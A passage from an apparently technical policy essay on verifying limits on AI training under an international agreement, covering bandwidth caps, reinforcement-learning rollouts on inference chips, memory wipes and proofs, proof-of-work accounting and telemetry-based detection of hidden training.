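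In the trillion-weight example, a rack of 72 H100s at 40 percent utilisation processes about 48,000 tokens in a ten-second step. Together, 13,900 racks process 670 million tokens per step, over ten times the batch of 63 million that Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek-V3. If 63 million tokens were the largest batch a run could use efficiently, steps would have to last about one second, and the slowdown at 10 megabytes per second would be close to 100-fold.

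DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than ordinary training does, but its tolerance is limited. According to the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted, the best total batch size roughly doubles when the number of replicas grows eightfold, so each replica's share falls to about a quarter of what it was. They tested at most eight replicas, so applying the formula to thousands is a large extrapolation.

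Critical batch size limits each training run, but not the total amount of training across runs. If the million chips trained ten models side by side, each run's batch would be close to DeepSeek-V3's and the slowdown would return to 9. The limit therefore helps an agreement that restricts individual training runs, because no single model could get more than a tenth of the remaining capacity, but it doesn't help one that restricts total training.

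### Splitting one model across racks

Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers among racks instead of giving each rack a full replica. In Scher and Thiergart's example, the tightest cap allowed 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 assuming the intermediate results sent between racks could be compressed a hundredfold. According to Epoch AI, the company Pluralis Research has since achieved up to hundredfold compression while training a model with 8 billion weights, by confining the intermediate results to a small subspace of their possible values.

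The loosest cap, 10 megabytes per second, looks weak against such a method. In the same example, it allows 100,000 tokens per second, about five times what the chips could process with no cap. Epoch AI explains that larger models suit this method better because the traffic per token grows in proportion to layer width, while the computing per token grows with the square of the width.

Pluralis's model has 8 billion weights, far fewer than the 50 trillion in that example. A verifier could add delay to the links as well as cap their bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart note that slow response times favour replicas over pipelines because replicas communicate far less often. Added delay should therefore hurt pipelines most. Users would notice a delay of several seconds, but not one of a few hundredths of a second.

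### How small an update could get

There is also a general argument that no fixed cap can stay safe forever. An update is calculated from the starting weights and some text. Anyone who has both can repeat the calculation, so the update contains no more information than the text does. In the trillion-weight example, a rack processes 1.4 million tokens between exchanges. At two bytes each, these tokens take up 2.9 megabytes, while the update takes up 27 gigabytes, about 9,500 times as much. Even at 125 kilobytes per second, the tokens would take 23 seconds to send. A cap low enough to prevent this would also block ordinary prompts and answers.

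The argument is correct about information, but the receiving rack has to repeat the whole calculation to turn the text back into an update, so it gains nothing from the other racks' work. A useful method needs updates that are small and take little computation to unpack. Evolution strategies come close, since racks exchange only scores, but pre-training a small model that way took Sarkar and colleagues around 180 times as many chip-hours as ordinary training. Very small updates are therefore possible now, but the extra computation would cancel most of their benefit for pre-training.

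The argument is also much weaker for traffic coming into a rack. Each rack needs the combined result of all the others' work, and the text behind that result is 20 billion tokens. At two bytes per token, that is 40 gigabytes, which is more than the compressed update it would replace. Even at one bit per token, the text would take up 2.5 gigabytes and need 5.6 hours to arrive at 125 kilobytes per second, a slowdown by a factor of about 67. A combined update might be compressible for some other reason, but the size of the text is no reason to expect it. A tight limit on incoming traffic may therefore stay effective longer than one on outgoing traffic, although it causes more trouble for services that read images or screens.

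Scher and Thiergart think better methods are unlikely to close the gap between gradients and tokens, but they expect the caps to need changing over time.

### Models that fit in one rack

For a model that one rack can train alone, S is 1 at any cap. A rack of 72 H100s at 40 percent utilisation performs about 9.1e23 FLOP in a year. By the common rule of 20 training tokens per weight, which Charles and colleagues follow, that is enough to train a model with 87 billion weights on 1.7 trillion tokens. The training state would take up about 1.4 of the rack's 5.8 terabytes of memory, so computing limits the model's size well before memory does. The same rack could repeat all of Covenant-72B's pre-training in a little over six months.

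The size of model a rack can train grows with the square root of the compute used. The same rack could train a model with about 275 billion weights in ten years, and a rack with chips two and a half times as fast could train one with about 138 billion in one year. The faster rack would also pass the draft agreement's limit of 1e24 FLOP in just over five months.

A million chips could train nearly 14,000 such models at once, using the chips' full 1.3e28 FLOP a year. A bandwidth cap can therefore support claims only about runs too large for one rack, not about total training. Most of the small models would be of little use as products, but developers also experiment on small models to learn how to train large ones, and a cap doesn't limit those experiments.

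Low-communication training has already prompted a change to the draft agreement. The old threshold for registering a group of chips was based on computing power, which allowed many small unregistered groups to train one model together. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore extended the threshold to memory. The new limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, which is still enough to hold the full training state of a model with 80 billion weights.

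## Reinforcement learning and data generation on inference chips

The formula C/S + U underestimates training capacity when restricted and undeclared chips share one job, as they can in reinforcement learning, where most of the work may be inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives this as its main objection to bandwidth caps. If a government hid 5 percent of its chips, those chips could compute the weight updates while the declared 95 percent generated rollouts, the attempts at tasks that the model learns from. The essay suggests that training would hardly slow under the checks prototyped so far. Scher and Thiergart built their proposals around pre-training and acknowledge that agreements might later have to cover inference or post-training.

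### One cycle

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) describes the reinforcement learning cycle for reasoning models. The model receives a batch of tasks and makes several attempts at each. A program scores every attempt, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running tests on code. Sometimes a second model does the scoring, which is also inference. The developer may then drop attempts that would add little to training. For example, under the most common method, the model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts get the same score.

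The training chips then run the backward pass and update the weights to make the better attempts more likely. The new weights go back to the chips that generate rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

| Step | Needs training hardware? | Traffic across the edge of a restricted rack |
|---|---|---|
| Generate rollouts | No | Short prompts in |
| Score them | No | Little |
| Select some | No | The selected text out |
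| Update the weights | Yes, with fast links | None, if other chips do it |
| Redistribute the weights | No | A full set of weights in |

Developers already separate the steps in this way for their own convenience. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes training software that runs rollouts and updates on different groups of chips, with the rollout chips pausing only to load new weights. In *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026), Li, Nie and colleagues combine rollout chips of several makes and ages, because large jobs now outgrow a single cluster. For the model described in *INTELLECT-2* (2025), Prime Intellect got most of the computing from rollout chips spread across the internet, some of them consumer graphics cards.

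### The share of computing that goes to rollouts

The largest published example is Beam, a model with 501 billion weights from the American developer Reflection AI. Its reinforcement learning ran on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips for four weeks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that 3.9 to 5.4 chips generated rollouts for every chip that computed updates, so 80 to 84 percent of the chips ran inference. Pre-training had taken 6,144 chips for 21.9 days. Reinforcement learning therefore used more than twice as much chip time as pre-training, and rollouts alone took over half of the two stages' combined chip time.

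*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI used 20 machines for rollouts and 8 for updates when it trained its 32-billion-weight reasoning model. The update machines spent three-quarters of their time waiting for rollouts. The report estimates that inference used about 5 times as much computing as updates for this model and 14 times as much for a smaller one, but the arithmetic that gives 14 for the smaller model gives 10 for the larger. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured that rollouts took 87 percent of the energy for the post-training specific to the 32-billion-weight reasoning model. They describe rollouts as "functionally identical" to serving a model at large scale, so a verifier can't expect to tell the two apart by how the chips behave.

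Other systems split their chips more evenly between rollouts and updates. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports 16 chips for rollouts and 8 for updates, and *OrchestrRL* (2026) reports 40 and 32. Rollouts took 63 to 87 percent of each cycle's time in the three production jobs in *Seer* (2025). They took only 49 to 58 percent in tests by Gholipour and colleagues, where the share rose as answers got longer.

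Reinforcement learning can also be a small part of a model's total training compute. Reasoning post-training for the larger Olmo 3 model took 97,000 chip-hours, compared with 1.12 million for the base model. But a government that already has a finished base model doesn't need to repeat the pre-training.

These are shares of chip time. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per weight and training on it takes 6, so a run that trained on every rollout would spend only a quarter of its FLOP on generation. Generation takes a larger share of chip time because a chip that generates one token at a time spends most of its time reading memory. The capacity C assumes a fixed utilisation, so it is also based on chip time, which makes chip time the right measure for the bound.

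### What the caps still prevent

A bandwidth cap does little to stop rollouts from leaving the inference hardware. Beam's run generated over 100 million rollouts. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, as Olmo 3's did, the text came to about 2 terabytes, or 7 kilobytes per second from each rack of 72 rollout chips. Even rollouts ten times as long would fit under the tightest cap, 125 kilobytes per second.

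Getting new weights into the racks is much harder. Even at the loosest cap, 10 megabytes per second, loading Beam at one byte per weight would take 14 hours. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generating one batch of rollouts typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. If weights were updated once per batch at that pace, rollouts under this cap would come from a model more than forty updates old.

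It is unclear how much delay reinforcement learning can tolerate. The essay's writer thinks a few hours would do no harm. But Instella-MoE's developers let rollouts fall only one update behind, and the system in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) discards tokens if the current model would give them a very different probability from the model that generated them. A prover could also send compressed weight changes instead of the full weights. With the compression that Covenant-72B achieved in pre-training, Beam's update would take 23 minutes at the loosest cap and 31 hours at the tightest. A cautious verifier should therefore assume that the loosest cap hardly slows reinforcement learning, while the tightest may slow it a lot.

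### Training on a fraction of the rollouts

A prover with few training chips would want each update to draw on as many rollouts as possible. In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) generated a large group of rollouts for each problem and trained only on the subset whose scores differed most from one another. If every rollout is either right or wrong, that subset is half successes and half failures. Keeping only the best rollouts worked much worse, because the model also learns from failures.

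Xu and colleagues varied how many attempts a 3-billion-weight model generated and trained on for each school mathematics problem. With 64 attempts per problem, performance barely fell until the model trained on one-sixteenth of them (four) or fewer. The essay cites one-sixteenth as the point where learning starts to suffer. Xu and colleagues call that fraction workable when resources are short, but recommend keeping between a quarter and a half. Generating more attempts stopped helping at about 64, and beyond 128 the results got worse, partly because generation took so long. All their models had 3 to 7 billion weights, so the one-sixteenth figure is weak evidence about frontier models.

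Most research, such as *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), instead tries to reach the same result with fewer rollouts, because rollouts are the expensive part of reinforcement learning for an ordinary developer. A prover with plenty of inference chips and few training chips would do the opposite, using more rollouts to save training compute. It may therefore choose a higher ratio of inference to training compute than published systems use.

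### The revised accounting

To include this division of labour, the verifier adds a third term:

residual training compute = C/S + U + min(a × C, k × U)

Here k is the amount of chip time spent generating rollouts that can usefully support one unit of chip time spent on updates, and a is the share of declared capacity that can generate and deliver rollouts. The third term cannot exceed what the declared chips can generate or what the undeclared chips can use. When k is zero, the formula reduces to its original form.

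In the example of a million declared chips running for a year, suppose the cap slows ordinary training by a factor of 1,000 but does not slow rollouts, so a = 1. The table uses k = 5 for systems like Beam and k = 14 for the smaller Olmo 3 model. The last row starts from k = 5 and assumes training on one rollout in sixteen, which raises k to 80.

| Rollouts per unit of updates (k) | Undeclared chips at 0.1% | Undeclared chips at 5% |
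|---|---|---|
| 0 (original formula) | 2.5e25 FLOP (1.3 × GPT-4) | 6.4e26 FLOP (32 × GPT-4) |
| 5 | 8.8e25 FLOP (4.4 × GPT-4) | 3.8e27 FLOP (190 × GPT-4) |
| 14 | 2.0e26 FLOP (10 × GPT-4) | 9.5e27 FLOP (470 × GPT-4) |
| 80 | 1.0e27 FLOP (52 × GPT-4) | 1.3e28 FLOP (660 × GPT-4) |

In the bottom right cell, the undeclared chips could use more rollouts than the million declared chips can generate, and the restriction no longer reduces the total.

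The slowdown factor matters much less than before. With k = 5 and 0.1 percent of chips undeclared, even an infinite slowdown would cut total capacity by only a seventh. Finding undeclared chips matters more, because each one found removes six chips' worth of capacity. Small stocks of chips also become more dangerous. The 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement allows outside monitored sites perform about 2e23 FLOP in a year at 40 percent utilisation, well below the limit of 1e24. With rollouts from 80 declared chips, the combined run would pass the limit in about ten months.

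The table counts computing, but a unit of computing may improve a model less in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. xAI reportedly used about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on its model Grok 4. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) estimates that the post-training used 1e26 FLOP and sees little improvement from it. Reflection AI, however, reports that Beam kept improving as the computing for reinforcement learning grew, with no sign of a plateau. This is a developer's account of its own product, but it is the more recent evidence.

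### Nvidia's H20

The American dispute over Nvidia's H20 was about whether to let China buy a chip suited to inference. To stay within export limits that counted mainly arithmetic speed, Nvidia gave the H20 about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but a fifth more memory bandwidth. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, rated it 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference and argued in 2025 that the government should stop the sales. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for 16 billion dollars. Those chips would equal about 195,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but 1.56 million in inference speed. A treaty that counted H20s by arithmetic speed would therefore record only an eighth of their capacity for rollouts.

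IFP argued that the export limits dated from a time when inference played little part in developing models. It said developers now needed inference for reinforcement learning and for producing training data, and proposed that the government also control memory bandwidth. Soon after IFP published this proposal, Nvidia disclosed that the government had restricted the sales under an existing rule on supercomputers, so officials did not have to accept the argument about inference. In July 2025 they agreed to license sales again.

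The H20 can also train models. *StaleFlow* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for a 7-billion-weight model, including the updates, on 64 H20s. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence for the third term. It compares three sets of chips that cost about the same to rent: 32 H800s (a version of the H100 with slower links), 88 H20s, and a mix of 24 H800s and 24 H20s. The mixed set finished 1.49 to 2.67 times faster than the others. Per dollar, the H20 was 2.72 times better than the H800 at rollouts, and the H800 was 3.12 times better at updates.

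### Synthetic data and distillation

Inference chips can also help train a model by generating its training text. Developers call this text synthetic data, and they call the process distillation when the aim is to make one model imitate another. The Olmo 3 team used 4.9 million chip-hours on older AMD chips to generate data. According to Morrison and colleagues' figures, this took about 2 gigawatt-hours of electricity, a sixth of the project's total and slightly more than all the final training runs together. Distillation is a standard last step for some developers. Beam and Solar Open 2 both use it to merge several specialist models into one.

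The same formula applies, with a different k. If generating data takes about as much chip time as training on it, as the electricity figures roughly suggest, k is 1. The total for a million chips then rises from 2.5e25 to 3.8e25 FLOP if 0.1 percent of chips are undeclared, and from 6.4e26 to 1.3e27 FLOP if 5 percent are.

This adds much less than reinforcement learning does, but it is harder to prevent because the permitted model can write the data itself. Checks on weights or outputs would find nothing wrong, since the weights in the rack are the approved ones, every answer comes from them, and the traffic is what the agreement allows. At the writing speed that Scher and Thiergart assume for Llama 3.1 405B, a million chips would produce about 2,000 trillion tokens a year. One percent of that is nearly as much as the 23.8 trillion tokens on which Reflection AI pre-trained Beam.

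A model trained only to imitate the permitted model would usually not surpass it. Ord explains that a developer can get around this by letting the permitted model work for longer on each problem. It writes many proofs or programs, software tests them, and the developer keeps the ones that pass. The new model then learns from better work than the permitted model normally produces. This works best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

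### Inference and compute thresholds

Ord also considers developers using the extra inference for users' tasks instead of for training. He cites an estimate that ten times more inference on a task can improve performance by the same amount as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. A model trained with 1e24 FLOP, the draft agreement's legal limit, might then perform like one trained with 1e27 FLOP if it used 10,000 times as much inference.

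Extra inference changes no weights, so it adds nothing to residual training compute. A government could get this improvement using only permitted chips, but every task would need the extra compute. Chips that could otherwise handle a million tasks at once would handle only a hundred. Current methods also stop improving after a few orders of magnitude of extra inference. Ord doesn't conclude that governments should abandon compute thresholds, since the largest models gain from extra inference too. One option he describes is a second, lower threshold for models trained to reason at length.

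Ord is more concerned about repeating a cycle in which a model uses extra inference to do better work and a new model then learns to match that work without the extra inference. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, this way, over about 1,160 rounds by his count. He notes that no developer had visibly done the same successfully with language models, and that the process might stall early.

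### Fixed models and tight output limits

Defenders of inference-only rules can reply that the third term assumes too much freedom. If the racks may run only approved models, and the verifier confirms that their outputs come from those models, a newer model cannot generate rollouts there. AlphaGo Zero's method would stop after one round, because the improved model couldn't run on the declared chips. Rollouts from the approved model would also become less useful as the model in training diverged from it.

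No check covers every output. If the verifier can't confirm a share c of the text leaving the racks, and training works with one rollout in s, then a is at most s × c. The essay puts c at about 1 percent for existing prototypes and sets a target of 0.01 percent. With s = 16 and k = 80, and assuming that racks send out all the text they generate, the million-chip example becomes:

| Share of output the verifier can't confirm | Undeclared chips at 0.1% | Undeclared chips at 5% |
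|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.0e27 FLOP | 1.3e28 FLOP |
| 1% | 1.0e27 FLOP | 2.7e27 FLOP |
| 0.01% | 4.5e25 FLOP | 6.6e26 FLOP |
| Original formula | 2.5e25 FLOP | 6.4e26 FLOP |

At 1 percent, the check is useless against the smaller hidden stock, which needs only 8 percent of the declared capacity when 16 percent remains available. At 0.01 percent, the reply largely succeeds, because the total comes within 3 percent of the original formula for the larger hidden stock and within a factor of two for the smaller one. This bound is conditional, however. If a better method could train on one rollout in 160, a check at 0.01 percent would leave about 2e26 FLOP of usable rollouts, ten times GPT-4's training compute.

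Accounting for more than 95 percent of the declared chips' computing would limit *a* to 5 percent, without any assumption about how far rollouts can be thinned. An *a* of 5 percent would still add up to 6.3e26 FLOP.

Neither measure affects the use of the approved model to write training data or to judge another model's attempts, since both are permitted inference. A tighter limit on output would reduce these uses only by reducing service to ordinary users equally. To do better, the verifier would have to find more of the undeclared chips, or learn what people ask the permitted models and who receives the answers, which the bandwidth cap was meant to make unnecessary.

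## Proving what fills memory and computing time

The verifier has to know what occupies the declared chips to keep them out of a hidden training run. Each chip has a fixed amount of memory and a fixed amount of computing time per year, and whatever the permitted work uses is unavailable for anything else. The verifier can ask the prover to account for the memory, the time or both.

### Filling memory from a short seed

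To check a prover's claim that a rack's memory is empty, the verifier could fill it with random numbers and later ask for them back. A rack that returned all of them would have had no room for anything else. Amodo Design has tested the idea. However, sending that much data is slow. *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey, estimates that sending 500 terabytes, enough to fill a whole rack including its disks, would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link.

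The rack can generate the numbers itself. The verifier sends a seed, a random number of perhaps 100 bits, and the chips expand it by a fixed procedure until the results fill the memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and sets a short time limit for each answer. It can check the answers by running the same procedure on the same seed.

The procedure has to be slow, because otherwise the chips could leave the memory free and work out each answer on request. Amodo's version uses a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can predict the result without running it. Each number depends on several earlier ones:

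L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ))

Here L(n) is the number at position n, H is the hash function, and p₁ to pₖ are the earlier positions that feed into it. To replace a missing number, the chips would have to recalculate a long series of others.

Numbers near the start of the series are still easy to recalculate, so the chips discard those and store only the hard ones. This makes filling the memory slow. To fill about 140 gigabytes, the chips store 4.4 billion numbers but have to calculate 9.1 trillion, which would take the test machine's processor 61 hours. As a remedy, samdorey describes splitting the memory into small pieces, each with its own shorter series. Replacing a missing number then takes at least 65,536 hash calculations, but the processor can do only about 40,900 in the one millisecond it has to answer.

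The margin is only 1.6, so a prover with a processor twice as fast could cheat. But the one-millisecond limit is generous, since data-centre networks respond in microseconds. The verifier could also demand longer series. The work of filling memory grows with the square of the logarithm of the series' length, so doubling the margin would add only about 13 percent to that work.

The number of queries determines how small a gap the verifier can find. If 1 percent of the memory lacks the right numbers, 300 random queries have a 95 percent chance of hitting the gap. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets a much stricter standard, because a rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each could hide a one-gigabyte model in 0.005 percent of its memory. Finding a gap that small takes about 60,000 queries, or one minute at a millisecond each. The verifier has to recalculate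 only the pieces it queries, which make up less than 1 percent of the rack's memory.

### Keeping the memory full

A single check shows that the memory was full at that moment. To show that it stays full, the verifier can keep sending new seeds. The chip expands each seed into a pattern as long as its memory, multiplies the pattern by the stored data bit by bit, adds up the results, and returns one bit showing whether the total is odd or even. That bit depends on everything in memory. A guess is right half the time, so the chance of guessing 20 answers in a row correctly is about one in a million. If the queries come as fast as the chip can answer them, the chip has no memory or time left for other work.

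This argument depends on how the machine's parts compare in speed. An H100 can read 100 gigabytes of its own memory in about 0.03 seconds, while its link to a disk carries about 10 gigabytes per second. If reading were the slowest part of the proof and the verifier allowed twice that time, the disk could supply only about 0.6 gigabytes before the deadline, so the chip would have to keep more than 99 percent of the data in its own memory. The machine's ordinary processor is a bigger worry. The proof also assumes that this processor is too slow to help with the answers, and it is an open question whether that holds for an H100. A proof built on matrix multiplication would probably be safer, because AI chips have a much larger lead over ordinary processors there.

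Connected chips make the proof harder still because they can hold data for one another, so the verifier has to fill and query all of them at the same time. The proof also has a theoretical gap, because a program can sometimes use full memory as working space and restore the contents before the verifier asks for them. This is probably of little use for training, but no one has proved that.

There are also simpler ways to check that a chip is idle, such as measuring its temperature. It is more useful to prove that a busy chip does only its declared job. Cryptographers have ideas for running a program so that the chip can work only on scrambled memory, but these methods are far too slow for a language model. A jointly staffed data centre, where technicians from both governments install the software together, might achieve the same with much less cryptography.

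A practical memory proof for a working rack accounts for the approved model, the working memory of its conversations, and filler data that occupies the rest. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested the filler on an H100. They stored a 60-gigabyte block of random data in the chip's memory and queried it at random intervals of up to two minutes. Responses took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the host computer's memory. When they also ran a model with 72 billion weights, the block no longer fitted on the chip, and the delay made this detectable.

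The check hardly slowed the models running beside it, but it left them only about 20 of the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory. Monfared and colleagues assume that neither the chip nor its host can be trusted. They give no rates of false alarms or missed violations, and they present the timings as indicators of use, not proof.

### Amodo Design's wipe test

A memory wipe uses the same proof, because filling the memory with the new numbers overwrites everything that was there before. The prover can then reload the approved model through a fast inward link.

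Amodo first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory along with an attached disk. It then measured hashing speeds on a machine with Nvidia H200 chips. Scaled up to one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, these speeds imply that wiping everything except the disks would take 43 minutes. The post originally gave different figures, but samdorey corrected them after finding that the calculation had left out part of the security requirement.

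Disks take much longer to fill. Amodo's one-terabyte disk was advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes per second, but it slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes and took about 95 minutes to fill. From this, samdorey estimates that a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk space could take more than 24 hours. Writing to several disks at once might shorten that. Both the 43 minutes and the 24 hours are extrapolations, and Amodo has not yet timed a wipe of a full rack.

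Some memory is also left after the wipe, because the operating system and drivers that carry it out cannot overwrite themselves. With a minimal operating system, samdorey expects less than one gibibyte to remain. Disks could retain much more, because they contain spare capacity that the machine's software cannot normally reach. One estimate, which assumes that Amodo's figures are per device, is that a full rack would keep about 110 terabytes this way if the prover could alter its disks. Even a fifth of that would be too much, because it could hold the full training state of a model with a trillion weights, which takes up 16 terabytes.

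The obvious solution is to keep disks out of the racks and store the approved models on separate servers. This still leaves the 43-minute wipe and the small remainder. Sending the random numbers over the backend network might be faster, since at 4 terabytes per second it could fill 500 terabytes in about two minutes. But Plan A removes that network, so this option would require keeping it and connecting it only to servers that the verifier controls. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo has not worked out how to wipe it.

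### How much a wiped rack can hold

After a wipe, undeclared data can come from only two places. It survived in memory that the wipe missed, or it arrived over the rack's links. This gives a simple bound:

undeclared data ≤ R + B × t

R is the unwiped memory in bytes, B is the bandwidth available for unverified incoming data, and t is the time since the wipe. The table gives B × t for two caps.

| Time since the wipe | 100 kilobytes per second | 10 megabytes per second |
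|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 30 megabytes | 3 gigabytes |
| 1 hour | 360 megabytes | 36 gigabytes |
| 8 hours | 2.9 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes |
| 24 hours | 8.6 gigabytes | 864 gigabytes |

This physically limits information from outside the rack or from before the wipe, but not what the chips calculate from it. A rack could receive a few megabytes of text, train the approved model on it, and fill hundreds of gigabytes with the result. The next wipe would erase that result, except for any part already sent out over the links.

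Frequent memory wipes limit training inside a single rack, which a bandwidth cap cannot do. At 40 percent utilisation, a rack of 72 H100s performs about 1e20 FLOP in an hour and 2.5e21 in a day. With daily wipes, training a model that never left the rack would reach only a quarter of the draft agreement's lower threshold of 1e22 FLOP. To continue training after a wipe, the prover would have to copy the model out of the rack beforehand and load it back afterwards. A cap of 10 megabytes per second would allow this for quite a large model. At 100 kilobytes per second, a day's traffic holds about 4 billion weights at two bytes each.

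Wipes also make low-communication training harder. Its updates are small, but over a long run they change nearly every weight. After a wipe restores the approved model, a rack needs the whole accumulated change before it can rejoin the training. For a trillion weights at one byte each, sending that change takes 28 hours at 10 megabytes per second, so a daily wipe would always happen before the transfer finished. If the prover could compress the change to 2 bits per weight, the transfer would take 7 hours at that speed and 29 days at 100 kilobytes per second.

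The same problem applies to racks that generate rollouts for reinforcement learning. If memory is wiped every eight hours, a full copy of Beam's 501 billion weights could not arrive between wipes, even at 10 megabytes per second. An adapter a hundredth of that size could arrive in about eight minutes at that rate. At 100 kilobytes per second it would take 14 hours, which is longer than the time between wipes. The limit on data is therefore physical, but the bound on training is conditional on how small a useful change to the approved model can be.

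### How often to wipe

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for wipes every few minutes. Its example is a three-gigabyte model, which takes just over eight hours to upload at 100 kilobytes per second, so a wipe every eight hours would be enough to stop it. Wiping every minute would limit models to about 5 megabytes, and the essay's writer knows of no capable model built from parts that small. Under the looser cap of 10 megabytes per second, the three-gigabyte model would upload in five minutes, so the verifier would need to wipe every few minutes.

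Amodo's method is too slow for this. A 43-minute wipe takes 3 percent of a rack's time if done once a day and 9 percent if done every eight hours. An hourly wipe would leave only 17 minutes of each hour for customers.

The unwiped memory also limits the benefit of frequent wipes. If one gibibyte survives each wipe, a link at 100 kilobytes per second needs about three hours to bring in another, so wiping more often than that gains little. If a gibibyte survives in each of a rack's 18 trays, the link needs more than two days to match it. With 110 terabytes of unwiped disk space, even a link at 10 megabytes per second would need four months, so wipes would be almost pointless.

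The essay's table of methods lists memory wipes as "maybe impractical", partly because firmware may hide some memory. A later note at the top says memory proofs and recomputing outputs are more promising than the table suggests, and that prototypes are expected within months. Wipes are useful because recomputation always misses some of the data leaving a rack. If it covered every bit, the contents of memory would hardly matter.

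### Pricing the declared work

Memory proofs do not show how the chips spend their time. To check this, the verifier reruns a sample of the declared jobs, records how long each takes, and uses these times to estimate the chip-hours that all the declared work needed. It then compares the estimate with the available chip-hours, which are the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period. The essay's target is for declared work to account for more than 95 percent of the available chip-hours.

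The prices have to be accurate. If the prover's chips can finish a job faster than the verifier's measurement suggests, they have time left over that the accounts show as busy. Let p be the share of chip-hours that the declared work appears to fill, and e the largest fraction by which the verifier may have overestimated the time. The unexplained share is then at most

f = 1 − p × (1 − e)

For the million chips running for a year, with declared work that appears to fill 98 percent of their time, this gives:

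| Possible error in the price (e) | Unexplained share (f) | Capacity left for training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2.5e26 FLOP (13 × GPT-4) |
| 1% | 3% | 3.8e26 FLOP (19 × GPT-4) |
| 5% | 6.9% | 8.7e26 FLOP (44 × GPT-4) |
| 20% | 21.6% | 2.7e27 FLOP (136 × GPT-4) |

To meet the 95 percent target, the verifier would have to know the speed of each job to within about 3 percent. This is hard because inference speed depends on how many requests a chip handles at once. One pass through the weights can serve all of them, so the same prompt can use several times more chip time on a lightly loaded rack than on a busy one. The verifier therefore has to reproduce how the prover grouped its requests, and allow for the possibility that the prover has faster software or chips than it declared.

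Chip-hour accounts also miss the arithmetic capacity that a chip leaves unused while it generates answers, usually more than half of the total. The prover could use this capacity for extra calculations that the verifier can check, but raising arithmetic use to 99 percent might slow inference more than tenfold. A memory proof helps limit what else the spare capacity can be used for, because a second job needs memory for its data.

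### Proof of work

Customers don't keep chips busy all day, so even an honest prover has hours it can't account for. It can fill them with proof of work, calculations that are slow to do but quick to check. In the best-known kind, used by Bitcoin, the chip tries inputs until a hash function gives a result below a target. If one input in 16 million succeeds, each solution takes about 16 million attempts on average.

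Hash puzzles are a poor fit for AI chips because they leave the matrix units idle, and nearly all training runs on those units. Monfared and colleagues therefore also built puzzles from matrix multiplication. They used matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, and multiplying two of these takes about 7e13 operations. The verifier can check the product by multiplying it by a random vector and comparing the result with that of multiplying the same vector by the two original matrices in turn. Five such checks take about 1/2,000 as many operations as the full multiplication and accept a wrong product at most one time in 32.

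The puzzles took longer when a language model ran on the same chip, and larger models caused longer delays. The tests can therefore reveal a hidden job, but the time for a single puzzle is weak evidence because it depends on luck. The relative error in the estimated speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions, so the verifier needs about 400 solutions for an error of 5 percent and 10,000 for 1 percent. A third kind of test avoids most of this randomness by using a calculation whose steps the chip has to perform in order. But it measures the chip's general-purpose units, so it provides little information about the matrix units.

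All the continuous tests used extra power and memory, and the hash and sequential puzzles visibly slowed inference. This overhead matters less if the prover runs the puzzles only in quiet hours, but puzzles that run only when the prover declares a chip idle provide no evidence about the hours when it declares the chip busy.

### Readings from inside the chip

A verifier can look for signs of training instead of accounting for everything that fills memory and computing time. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a detector from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and data transfers. They took each reading once a second. MIRI, where Rahman works, values the method because the verifier doesn't have to read what is on the chip.

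The data came from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop card to the B200. Training accounted for 867 runs, inference for 352, and other work such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining for the rest. The detector used half a minute of readings to distinguish training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It missed about 1 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the rest. At that rate, a million chips doing only permitted work would cause about 30,000 false alarms every half-minute, so the verifier would have to combine many readings before acting.

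Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and retraining the detector on the disguises. The detector was right 95 percent of the time on average against families of disguise it had not seen, and at least 99.6 percent of the time when the training ran on several chips. It caught between 43 and 87 percent of new disguises designed with knowledge of an earlier detector. Once it had trained on examples of a disguise, it caught every case. The largest machines in the tests had eight chips, so the results are weak evidence about sites with thousands.

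They also argue that there is a physical limit to disguising training as inference, because training takes about three times as much energy per token. The verifier can use this difference only if it knows how many tokens the chip processed. A chip that draws full power for an hour could be training a model or serving about three times as many tokens, and the verifier needs the accounts of declared work to tell which.

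All these accuracy figures assume that the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari say that a real system would need protected counters, signed readings and a way to confirm that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. Without these, an owner could report false numbers. The results therefore apply fairly well to a cloud company watching customers who don't control the hardware, but they give no assurance against a state that controls the hardware itself.

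### Power meters outside the chip

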